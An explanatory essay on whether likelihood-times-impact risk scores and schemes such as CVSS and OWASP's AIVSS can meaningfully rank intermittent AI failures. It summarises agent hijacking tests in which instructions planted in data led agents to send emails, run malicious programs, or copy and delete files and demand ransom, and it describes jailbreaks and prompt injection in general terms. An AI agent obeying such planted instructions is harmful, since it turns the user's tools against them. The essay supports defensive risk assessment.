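# Whether likelihood-times-impact scores are meaningful for AI failures that occur only some of the time

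## What the scores are, and why AI failures are hard to score

A likelihood-times-impact score is a number or colour used to rank a risk. An assessor rates how likely a failure is and how harmful it would be, each on a short scale, and combines the two ratings. Hospitals, engineering firms and government departments have long ranked risks this way. Organisations now do the same with faults in AI systems, such as a chatbot giving out dangerous instructions or an office assistant forwarding a confidential file to the wrong person. They usually find more faults than they can repair at once, so they use the score to decide which to repair first. But many AI faults appear on some runs and not on others, so "how likely is it?" has no single obvious answer.

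### A small example

The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories on one axis, impact categories on the other, and a priority level in each cell. A typical example is the *Model matrix* that the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA) wrote for the UK's health service. The assessor rates impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), then multiplies the two.

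| Impact | Rare (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Major (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Moderate (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Minor (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Negligible (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Products from 1 to 3 count as low risk, 4 to 6 as moderate, 8 to 12 as high and 15 to 25 as extreme. The grade helps decide who in the organisation manages the risk and how urgently.

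An invented company has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and can open their files. The assistant quotes some customers too low a delivery charge, and the company covers the difference. This happens constantly and costs little each time, so it has a likelihood of 5, an impact of 1 and a score of 5. The assistant might also send one customer's file to another customer. The company doesn't expect this to happen, so the likelihood is 2. A legal claim would cost between £10,000 and £100,000, which is an impact of 3 on the NPSA's scale for claims, so the score is 6. Both risks are moderate, and the leak ranks slightly higher.

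The exercise takes minutes, which largely explains its popularity. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) mentions uses from highway construction to the World Health Organization's assessments of acute health events. It quotes the international standard on risk assessment, which lists ease of use and rapid ranking as strengths. A matrix also works without data. The NPSA asks assessors to use a frequency if they have one, a probability if they don't, and the verbal descriptions if they have neither, so something that "might happen or recur occasionally" gets a 3. Colours make the result readable at a glance. JPT's *Risk management*, an article from the petroleum industry, describes a convention in which green means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means that somebody must act.

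A risk score doesn't show how much the raters knew. In *Inherent risk assessment*, its guidance on rating uses of AI, the Australian Government tells agencies to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. This is a reasonable precaution, but readers then can't tell from the score whether a rating of "likely" was based on thousands of test runs or chosen to settle a disagreement.

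### Official definitions, and expected harm

Official definitions of risk include both likelihood and impact. The EU's AI Act (*Article 3*, European Commission website) defines risk as the "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, describes risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and, for harmful events, as "a function of" the two.

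"Combination", "composite measure" and "function" leave the method open, so neither definition requires multiplication, let alone the multiplication of ratings from 1 to 5. The Australian Government's *Risk assessment for use of AI* has a matrix for AI uses that assigns Low, Medium or High to each cell without any arithmetic. An unlikely but severe outcome is High, and an almost certain but minor one is Medium. If likelihood and severity were each numbered from 1 to 5, both outcomes would score 10. The matrix gives severity more weight in this comparison, which a plain product of ratings cannot do.

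There is one calculation in which multiplying is right. Expected harm is the average loss over a stated period, weighting each possible loss by its probability:

$$E = p_1 L_1 + p_2 L_2 + \dots + p_n L_n$$

Here each *L* is the total loss under one possible outcome for the period, and each *p* is the probability of that outcome. Suppose the company in the example estimates an 80% chance of no leak in a given year, a 15% chance of a leak costing £40,000, and a 5% chance of one costing £80,000. The expected harm is then £0 + £6,000 + £4,000, or £10,000 a year.

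For a failure that recurs often, the sum simplifies to the number of exposures times the share of them that fail times the average loss per failure. An exposure is one run in real use in which the failure could occur, whether or not an attacker is involved. If the assistant answers 20,000 questions about delivery a month and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 4,800 mistakes a year. At £20 each, they cost £96,000, more than nine times the expected harm of the leak, which the score ranked first. If each mistake cost £2 instead, the yearly total would be £9,600, and the leak would be the slightly larger risk. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which risk is larger.

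Likelihood and impact scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they show only order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares such numbers to ranks in a sports event. The runner who comes fourth did not take twice as long as the one who came second, and a likelihood of 4 need not be twice a likelihood of 2. Differences, sums and products of these scores therefore have no fixed meaning, whereas probabilities and sums of money can be multiplied. Krisper retells an example about two fuel leaks that shows how the scores can mislead. One ounce leaks five times an hour in one place, and ten pounds leak once a week in another. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, and the larger spill would get the higher severity and so the higher priority. Yet the small leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, about five times as much.

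Expected harm also leaves out information. A certain loss of £10,000 and a 1% chance of losing £1 million have the same expected harm, but few companies would treat them alike. Still, expected harm has a unit and covers a stated period, so someone can later compare it with what the company lost.

### Failures that come and go

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model, given the same harmful request, might therefore begin with a refusal 49 times in 50 and begin to comply the other time. Because each piece depends on the ones before it, an answer that begins by complying may well continue to comply.

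Developers can turn off the random drawing so that the model always takes the most probable piece. That removes much of the variation, but users still phrase the same request in different ways, and a synonym or a stray comma can shift the probabilities enough to change the answer. Inputs vary further for agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email account, a browser or a command line. Whatever the tools return becomes part of the agent's input, and the contents of an inbox, for example, usually change from one day to the next.

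The result is a stochastic failure, which the same system shows on some runs and not on others. An ordinary software bug occurs every time its conditions are met. If a web shop's program crashes whenever the basket is empty, a tester who has reproduced the crash once knows its conditions, and the only open question about likelihood is how often customers meet them. The likelihood of a stochastic failure also depends on how often the system fails once the conditions hold. This makes repairs harder to check as well. The tester can run the empty-basket case once more to see whether the crash is gone, but a failure that occurs on 2% of runs has about an 82% chance of not appearing in ten runs even if the repair had no effect.

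Some ordinary bugs are also probabilistic. In a race condition, two parts of a program use the same data at nearly the same moment, and the outcome depends on which gets there first. Two withdrawals from one bank account may both read the balance before either has updated it, so the bank pays out money the customer does not have. This may happen once in a million transactions and never on the tester's machine. But once programmers find the cause, they can usually remove the bug, for instance by making the second withdrawal wait for the first. A language model's bad answer seldom comes from a faulty line of code. Developers retrain the model or add filters, which typically lowers the failure rate rather than eliminating it, and they then have to estimate the new rate. NIST (2025) lists the "intrinsic randomness" of machine learning among the obstacles to using formal program verification to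 protect model training from tampering.

### Attackers, attempts and success rates

Some failures, such as the misquoted delivery charges, need no attacker, but others happen because somebody is trying to cause them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and that the agent follows as if its user had given it. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection in its glossary and also recognises a direct form, in which the attacker is the user and types the instruction in. These terms may change, because NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026 on a draft new edition of the glossary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026).

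An attempt is one try by an attacker, answered by one run of the model or agent. A campaign is all the attempts that one attacker makes at one goal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed, and it is specific to a particular attacker, model, set of tasks and judge. The judge is the person or system that decides whether an output counts as a failure.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows how much the measured failure rate depends on those particulars. CAISI's staff tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that later ones have long since replaced, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. They gave each agent a legitimate job in a simulated workplace and planted malicious instructions in the data it would read while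 working. They counted an agent as hijacked if it carried out the planted task. The strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded 11% of the time in one of the simulated settings. Attackers who then targeted this specific model raised that to 81%, on tasks they had not used to develop the attack. Across five selected planted tasks, the average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

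An assessor using a five-point likelihood scale must choose a single score, and it is far from clear which of these percentages should determine it. None of them estimates how often anyone will attack the company's agent in a year. NIST also warns in its risk framework that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use.

Impact is no easier to score than likelihood. CAISI's five planted tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, to running a malicious program, to copying out the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The success rate for stealing files was low, but CAISI's staff argue that it still deserves serious attention because much more is at stake. A single average across the five tasks would hide this difference, which a repair team needs to know about.

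### What "meaningful" can mean

A score can be meaningful in more than one sense, and it may qualify in one and fail in another.

One way to test a comparison between two scores is to change the numbers on the scale while keeping the levels in the same order. Instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, an organisation could number its levels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which is among the options that Krisper lists. The risks haven't changed, but the misquoted charges now score 16 × 1 = 16 and the leak 2 × 4 = 8, where before they scored 5 and 6. So the ranking of these two risks depends on how the levels are numbered. But a risk that rates higher than another on both scales scores higher under any numbering, as long as the numbers are positive and keep their order.

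A ranking can also be tested by checking whether risks with higher scores have larger expected harm. Vatanpour and colleagues tried this with infections from blood transfusions in Canada, multiplying each infection's frequency by a number for its severity and comparing the result with its place in a matrix. The matrix separated low from medium risks correctly, although risks within the low category differed a thousandfold. They found wrong orderings only after adding hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that the matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. The result is fairly favourable, but they had tied their likelihood categories to measured frequencies, with each category ten times the one below. A team that picks "possible" or "likely" from a verbal description is not basing its choice on measured frequencies.

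The most practical test of a score is whether acting on it prevents more harm than following a simpler rule. A crude score that ranks some pairs of failures wrongly may still pass if the alternative is to repair faults in the order people reported them. A more respectable score may fail because it leads to the same choice as the simpler rule. The invented company's score put the leak first, but so would a rule that ignored likelihood and started with whichever failure does the most damage when it happens. Eliminating leaks would save an expected £10,000 a year, while halving the misquoted charges would save £48,000.

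## How current schemes score AI vulnerabilities

Many software security teams already come close to starting with the most damaging failure. They rate the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score reflects how an attacker could use the flaw and what damage would follow, but it does not estimate how often anyone will attack. A recent scheme for AI agents starts from the CVSS score, so it has the same gaps.

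### CVSS and attacks that need repeating

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 4.0, the assessor picks a level for each of eleven metrics. Five describe the attack: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on special conditions, what privileges it takes, and whether a user has to do something. The other six cover loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, three for the flawed system and three for other systems the attacker can reach through it. FIRST had experts compare groups of similar combinations of levels and derived a score for each group from their answers, rather than multiplying the levels. A calculator looks up the group's score and adjusts it slightly for the particular combination. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0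 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

Chance affects the score through the Attack Requirements metric, which has two levels, None and Present. An assessor chooses Present if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. The specification's examples include a race condition that the attacker must win, and it allows for attacks that may need several attempts against the same target. A jailbreak that works once in 50 attempts seems to fit, since the attacker can't control which words the model samples. But one that works once in 50,000 fits equally well, and the two would get the same score if they were otherwise alike.

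CVSS also assumes an attacker. The invented company's delivery charges are misquoted without one, so an assessor would have to pretend that somebody was exploiting the misquotes to rank them against the leak using CVSS.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, released version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in March 2026. OWASP argues that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent than in a passive program. Its example is an SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input. This is already dangerous in a reporting tool. An agent might go on to read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. AIVSS therefore takes the CVSS score as a baseline and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

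$$\text{uplift} = (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T$$

$$\text{AIVSS score} = (B + \text{uplift}) \times M$$

*B* is the CVSS base score, so 10 − *B* is the room left above it. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each of which the assessor rates 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). Autonomy, for example, gets 1 if the agent can act in production or critical systems without a human's approval, and 0.5 if it can do so only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks. The other nine factors are:

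- the breadth and power of the agent's tools
- its reliance on natural-language instructions
- its use of information about its surroundings
- non-determinism
- opacity
- memory
- the ability to switch identities
- dealings with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The threat multiplier *T* is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor *M* is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a severity band using the CVSS thresholds.

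Suppose a flaw has a CVSS base score of 5.0 and a known exploit, in an agent that has no effective mitigations and whose other nine factors add up to 5. If non-determinism is scored 0, the uplift is 5 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.425 and the final score is 7.4. If it is scored 1, the uplift is 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.91 and the final score is 7.9. Both scores are rated High. The effect shrinks as the base score rises, because the uplift is proportional to the gap between the base score and 10. With a base score of 9.4, moving non-determinism from 0 to 1 adds only 0.06.

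OWASP defines the factor as the variance in output or action for identical inputs, so it doesn't measure how often the agent fails, either. Suppose one agent obeys a malicious email every time and another obeys it on half of its runs. The second agent varies more, so it could score 7.9 while the first, which is twice as likely to obey, scores 7.4. Unpredictability could reasonably count against an agent, because testers can easily miss an intermittent failure. But that would be a reason to widen the uncertainty around an estimated failure rate, and AIVSS has no such estimate.

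In its account of the theory behind AIVSS, OWASP calls for a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", because a flaw in an agent may appear only under certain random conditions. But the AIVSS formula doesn't include a probability. The closest term is the threat multiplier, which depends on whether an exploit exists and whether anyone uses it. The attacks that succeeded 11% and 81% of the time in CAISI's hijacking tests were both working exploits, so both would get a multiplier of 0.97. Evidence of real attacks would raise the earlier score of 7.4 only to 7.5.

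OWASP keeps the two highest multipliers close together because many exploits of agents are written in plain language that anyone can reuse, and because AI systems can turn a published description into a working attack. These are good reasons to expect attempts soon after a flaw becomes public, but they give little indication of how many will succeed.

The scores also leave out success rates when developers improve their defences. Suppose a well-tested filter cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%, and an assessor counts it as a strong mitigation. The score falls from 7.9 to 5.3. A better filter that cut the rate to 0.05% would also bring the score to 5.3, although a hundred times fewer attempts would get through. OWASP limits the reduction to a third because it judges that no mitigation can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It describes the limit as provisional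 and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work. In an article by the software security company ReversingLabs, Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo similarly says of prompt injection that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". That is probably right, but a mitigation could still cut the probability a thousandfold.

### What AIVSS does to a repair queue

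OWASP gives one worked example for each of its ten core categories of agent risk. In every example, it assumes a known exploit and no effective mitigation.

| Example | CVSS base | Sum of factors | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes over an agent that directs other agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Compromised software library takes over the agent's host | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
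| Agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Crafted message sends a chain of agents into error states | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| False data makes an agent shut down a city's water supply | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Insider poisons the database behind a public relations agent | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
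| Agents' logs are missing or wrong | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Attacker gradually steers an assistant into inaccurate answers | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Under CVSS, three of the ten flaws are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so a team using the AIVSS scores would give seven flaws the same top priority, including the shutdown of a city's water supply and the extortion of one executive.

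Some high scores are expected because OWASP chose serious categories. But the AIVSS formula would also raise the score of a trivial flaw. A CVSS base score of 0 means a flaw has no impact on any system. If the factors add up to 6.5, as in the last two rows, the formula turns that 0 into 6.3, near the top of Medium.

The uplift may not change the order of flaws within a single agent. If two flaws have the same factor ratings, exploit maturity and mitigations, the one with the higher CVSS base also scores higher under AIVSS, unless rounding produces a tie. The uplift can reorder flaws in different agents, or flaws whose factors the assessor has rated differently, so it may help an organisation with many agents see which ones need tighter permissions. Where the uplift is much larger than the base, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the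 underlying flaw. The separate factor ratings are more useful for that decision than the total score.

In all ten examples, OWASP sets Attack Requirements, the only CVSS metric that explicitly covers repeated attempts, to None. Yet its notes on the last example mention "trial-and-error", and its notes on the deepfake example describe the outcome as probabilistic. OWASP does rate both attacks as highly complex, which lowers their base scores.

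OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and should not be averaged across findings. The same objection applies inside the formula, which adds up ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the result. Adding them makes full reliance on natural language count as much as a full ability to self-modify. OWASP also lists the factors that matter most for each category, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula gives all ten equal weight.

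OWASP advises that the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful because it crosses from Medium to High, while the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 is not, because both are Critical. Under the scoring formula, however, the second gap can require a larger change in the factors than the first. If there is a known exploit and no effective mitigation, a CVSS base of 5.1 gives 6.8 when the factors add up to 3.5, and 7.2 when they add up to 4.5. Two half-point disagreements between assessors would be enough to produce that gap, for instance over whether an agent's logs are fragmentary or its decisions untraceable. Under the same conditions, a base of 9.0 gives 9.4 when the factors add up to 4, and 9.7 when they add up to 7, a difference equivalent to an agent gaining autonomy, powerful tools and long-term memory.

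In this comparison, OWASP's advice gives weight to the smaller difference between the agents and none to the larger one. A cut-off has to fall somewhere, and a team might sensibly promise to repair High flaws within a week and Medium ones within a month. Crossing 7.0 then changes the repair deadline, though the risk may hardly have changed.

A December 2025 OWASP survey offers limited evidence on whether experts would agree with the resulting order. OWASP asked contributors to the project to rank the ten categories by severity. They put access control violations first, closely followed by attacks on critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked examples, however, goal manipulation has the lowest score, while cascading failures, which contributors ranked near the bottom, score 9.4. The two orders are only loosely comparable, because contributors ranked whole categories,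 each example covers a single scenario, and the goal manipulation scenario is mild. OWASP calls the survey an external validation signal, which overstates its independence because the respondents were the project's own contributors.

### An earlier trial of four general schemes

Before AIVSS, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied four general scoring schemes to attacks against language models. The schemes differ in which factors they rate and how they combine the ratings.

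| Scheme | What goes in | How it is combined | What comes out | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Ratings of damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability | Average | A number | Reproducibility: how reliably the attack works |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Eight ratings for likelihood and eight for impact | Average of each set, then a risk matrix | A severity level | Likelihood ratings, such as ease of exploit |
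| CVSS | Levels for the attack and its impact | Lookup and adjustment | A score from 0 to 10 | Attack Requirements, in version 4.0 |
| SSVC | Answers to a few multiple-choice questions | Decision tree | A recommended action | Whether anyone is exploiting the flaw |

DREAD at least includes a success rate, under reproducibility. But the assessor still has to convert the rate into a rating, and because DREAD averages its ratings, a high one for discoverability can offset a low one for reproducibility.

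Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected 56 attacks, eight for each of seven types. Two types were jailbreaks, one with access to the model's internals and one without. The other five were prompt injection, inputs that evade detection, inferring what data a model was trained on, copying a model, and poisoning a model. Scoring every attack by hand could have taken months or years, so they used three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI). They averaged the three ratings for each factor, rounded the result and checked the models' reasoning.

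Mansour Bahar and Wazan first tested this method on nine known software vulnerabilities that already had official ratings. The models reproduced the full set of CVSS levels for seven of the nine. They matched all four SSVC answers for only one vulnerability, although three-quarters of the individual answers agreed. Mansour Bahar and Wazan consider these results close, and attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments.

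They measured spread in the numerical schemes with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For CVSS and SSVC they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same answer and rises as the answers spread more evenly over the options. They found little variation across the 56 attacks, though schemes with more general factors separated the attacks somewhat better. They concluded that many existing factors suit attacks on language models poorly, especially factors with a fixed set of permitted values, and called for new metrics.

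Scores that are nearly all alike are little use for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. But the finding is weaker evidence against the schemes than it appears. The study had no separate measure of how dangerous each attack was, so some attacks may have scored alike because they were about equally dangerous. Averaging three models' ratings and rounding them also tends to make scores more similar. And the impact of many of these attacks depends on the product. A prompt injection can do more harm to an agent with access to a mailbox than to a chatbot that can only talk.

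### Votes and incident records in OWASP's Top 10

OWASP also publishes a ranked list of the main risks in applications built on large language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but OWASP (2026) announced that the new edition also draws on thousands of real incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes the method. It is an exploratory analysis by two leaders of the project and is separate from the official release. The final ranking weights the experts' vote at 0.75 and the incident data at 0.25.

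For the incident side, Lambros and Wilson gathered 7,714 records from three databases of software vulnerabilities and one of harms involving AI. Classifiers sorted 6,639 of them into 20 categories, and a statistical model then corrected each category's count for classifier errors. For example, if a classifier assigns 100 records to a category, 80 of them correctly, and those 80 are half of the records that belong there, the corrected count is 80 divided by 0.5, or 160. This kind of correction can account for misclassified records but not for unreported incidents.

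Prompt injection shows how much the weights matter. It ranks first, but on raw incident counts it would not make the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop such attacks, so that fewer clean exploits reach the public databases. This is plausible, but the count alone can't confirm it. A low count could also mean that few people attack, or that victims don't notice or don't report attacks. One database entry may describe a flaw that a researcher found and no criminal ever used, or one that attackers exploited thousands of times. Nor can a failure rate be calculated from these counts, because the databases don't record how many runs went well.

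ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders gave the vote three times the weight of the data because they regard the list as a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year to override practitioners. They say the data's one-quarter weight is enough to move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence are far apart. This caution is reasonable given how incomplete the records are, but it means the order mostly reflects what practitioners worry about.

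The list gives much the same result as the invented company's risk matrix. A file sent to the wrong customer counts as sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second. Misquoted delivery charges count as misinformation, which Infosecurity Magazine reports as seventh, up from ninth, although it is among the most frequent categories in the incident data. A team that fixed its faults in the list's order would fix the leak first, whether the assistant misquoted 2% or 20% of delivery charges.

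## What a risk matrix can and cannot rank

Renumbering the levels reversed the order of the invented company's two risks, but not every comparison can be reversed this way. Measurement theory, which studies what the numbers on a scale can mean, offers a way to tell which ones can.

### Comparisons that survive relabelling

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types, which Krisper lists with the operations each allows. A nominal scale only distinguishes things, as the names of fruits do. An ordinal scale also ranks them. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are also meaningful, and on a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, ratios are too.

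The type of scale determines which changes to its numbers leave their meaning unchanged. On a ratio scale, people can switch units, which multiplies every value by the same constant. On an ordinal scale, they can replace the numbers with any others in the same order. A comparison is meaningful if it holds under every allowed change. Comparisons of expected harm pass this test, since a risk with a higher expected cost in pounds also has a higher expected cost in pence.

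When ordinal ratings are multiplied, the ranking of risks can depend on how the levels are numbered, even if their order stays the same. Suppose one risk has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5, and another has 3 for both. The products are 10 and 9, so the first risk ranks higher. Renumbering the likelihood levels from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 keeps their order but changes the products to 10 and 12, so the second risk ranks higher.

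The same relabeling can reverse the order of any two risks when one is likelier and the other more harmful. Stretching the gap between their likelihood levels far enough puts the likelier one first, and stretching the gap between their impact levels far enough puts the more harmful one first. A five-by-five matrix has 25 cells, which make 300 pairs. In 200 of them, one cell is at least as high on both scales, so relabeling cannot change the order, but in the other 100 the order depends on the labels. A team needs help with those 100 pairs, because it can order the other 200 without a matrix.

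Adding the likelihood and impact ratings is no safer than multiplying them, and can rank risks in a different order. A risk with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 has a sum of 6 and a product of 5, while one with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3 has a sum of 5 and a product of 6. The first risk ranks higher by sum, and the second by product. Talbot (2017) is therefore wrong to assert in *What's right with risk matrices?*, a practitioner's defence of the method, that sums and products give the same results for setting priorities.

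Severity ratings for AI harms are often ordinal at best. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way of ranking such harms, gives the example of annotators who agree that financial loss is worse than minor inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, but would disagree about how much worse each is than the last. Even the order is doubtful in some cases, since most people would rather get a bruise than lose their savings.

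At least one AI provider still multiplies ratings. Its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores each hazard from 1 to 64 as likelihood times severity times observability, with higher observability scores for hazards that are harder to detect. A comparison between two hazards is safe when one rates higher on every factor, and adding a third factor makes this less likely. If the hazards have different and unrelated ratings on every factor, one rates higher on all of them half the time with two factors, but only a quarter of the time with three.

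Some of these reversals don't show when scores are grouped into grades. On the NPSA's grid, products of 9, 10 and 12 are all high, so neither risk in the example would change grade. BSO (2026), a support body for Northern Ireland's health service, uses the same grid. An organisation can also leave out the numbers and colour each cell directly, as the Australian Government does in its matrix for AI uses. Relabelling then can't change anything, but somebody still has to choose the colours.

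### Cox's conditions on the colours

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked which colourings agree with the actual size of the risks. The analysis assumes that likelihood and impact each have a true value between 0 and 1, that every category covers an interval of those values, and that the size of a risk is the product of the two. Green marks the lowest priority and red the highest. Cox then sets three conditions:

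- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a line that rises from a green cell to a red one must cross a cell of some other colour, so a small increase in likelihood and impact can't turn a green risk red.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour, as far as possible.

The last condition says "as far as possible" because risks of equal size lie along a curve on which likelihood falls as impact rises, and the cells' vertical and horizontal borders can't follow that curve. Cox therefore enforces the condition for red and green but allows exceptions for the colours in between.

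Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* works through the consequences. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would slope down across both cells, leaving larger risks above it in the green cell and smaller ones below it in the red cell. A red cell also can't be in the lowest row or column, because those categories start at zero, so every cell in them contains risks smaller than some in the green corner.

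Together the three conditions force the whole lowest row and column to be green, and rule out red in the row and column next to them. For a four-by-four matrix with three colours, that leaves a single possible design:

| Impact | Lowest likelihood | Second | Third | Highest likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Third | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Second | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
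| Lowest | Green | Green | Green | Green |

A three-by-three matrix also has only one, with red in the top right corner alone.

The top left cell, which holds the most harmful failures in the lowest likelihood category, has to be green, which is a problem for anyone worried about rare disasters. This result depends on two of Cox's assumptions, that the lowest likelihood category extends down to zero and that no impact exceeds 1. It doesn't bind an organisation that defines "rare" as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 and whose impact scale includes losses in the billions. But if "rare" means "less than 1%", the same category covers failures with probabilities of one in 101 and one in a billion, and no single colour is right for both.

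Cox lists four limitations of matrices in general. They have poor resolution, they sometimes give a smaller risk the higher rating, their categories are a bad basis for allocating money and staff, and different people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. On resolution, Cox estimates that a typical matrix can "correctly and unambiguously" compare less than 10% of randomly selected pairs of hazards.

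A matrix can be some help with many of the pairs that Cox's percentage leaves out. In a two-by-two matrix cut at 0.5 on both scales, a risk is Low if both values are below the cut, High if both are above it, and Medium otherwise. If risks are spread evenly over the matrix, one-eighth of all pairs consist of a High and a Low, and their order is certain. Three-eighths share a rating. The remaining half consist of a Medium and either a Low or a High, and the ratings order these pairs correctly more often than not, though never with certainty.

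### When the ratings come out backwards

Cox also shows that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning a team would do better by tossing a coin. In this example, the two-by-two matrix is the same, but likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75, so likelier failures do less harm.

| Likelihood | Impact | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
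| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

If the likelihood is *p* and the impact is 0.75 − *p*, the size of the risk is *p* × (0.75 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is 0.375 and decreases on either side. Risks with *p* between 0.25 and 0.5 are rated Low, and their size is at least 0.125. All the others are rated Medium, and their size is at most 0.125. No risk is rated High, because likelihood and impact would both have to exceed 0.5, and they add up to only 0.75. Every Low risk is therefore at least as large as every Medium one, so a team that starts with the Medium risks deals with the smaller risks first.

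Negative correlation between likelihood and impact makes a complete reversal possible, but whether it happens depends on where the risks lie relative to the cut-offs. If the two values add up to 1.25 instead, the correlation is just as strong, but every risk is either Medium or High, and every High risk is larger than every Medium one. Critics often say that matrices fail when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, which is too broad.

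There is reason to expect a negative correlation between frequency and severity in AI failures. As Vatanpour and colleagues point out, risk management makes the gravest hazards rarer, because people concentrate their precautions on them. In their data on blood transfusions, the rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. Similarly, a company might require a person to approve any large payment its AI agent proposes, but let small refunds through unchecked. Repairs have the same effect, because once a team has dealt with the failures that are both common and serious, the common minor ones and the rare serious ones remain.

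Likelihood and impact could also be positively correlated. An agent with wide permissions has more ways to fail than one with narrow permissions, and its failures do more harm. A company that compares many different agents may therefore find that likelihood and impact rise together, while a company that compares faults within one well-guarded agent finds the opposite. Ranking with a matrix is more dangerous in the second case. Even a strong correlation needn't cause errors, though, and it caused none among the actual transfusion infections.

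### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, examined matrices published as good practice. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and, from 527 results, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. They then dropped papers that repeated the same example, which left 30. Because the sample includes only papers that recommended matrices, it shows what advocates considered worth copying but can't show how oil companies in general make decisions.

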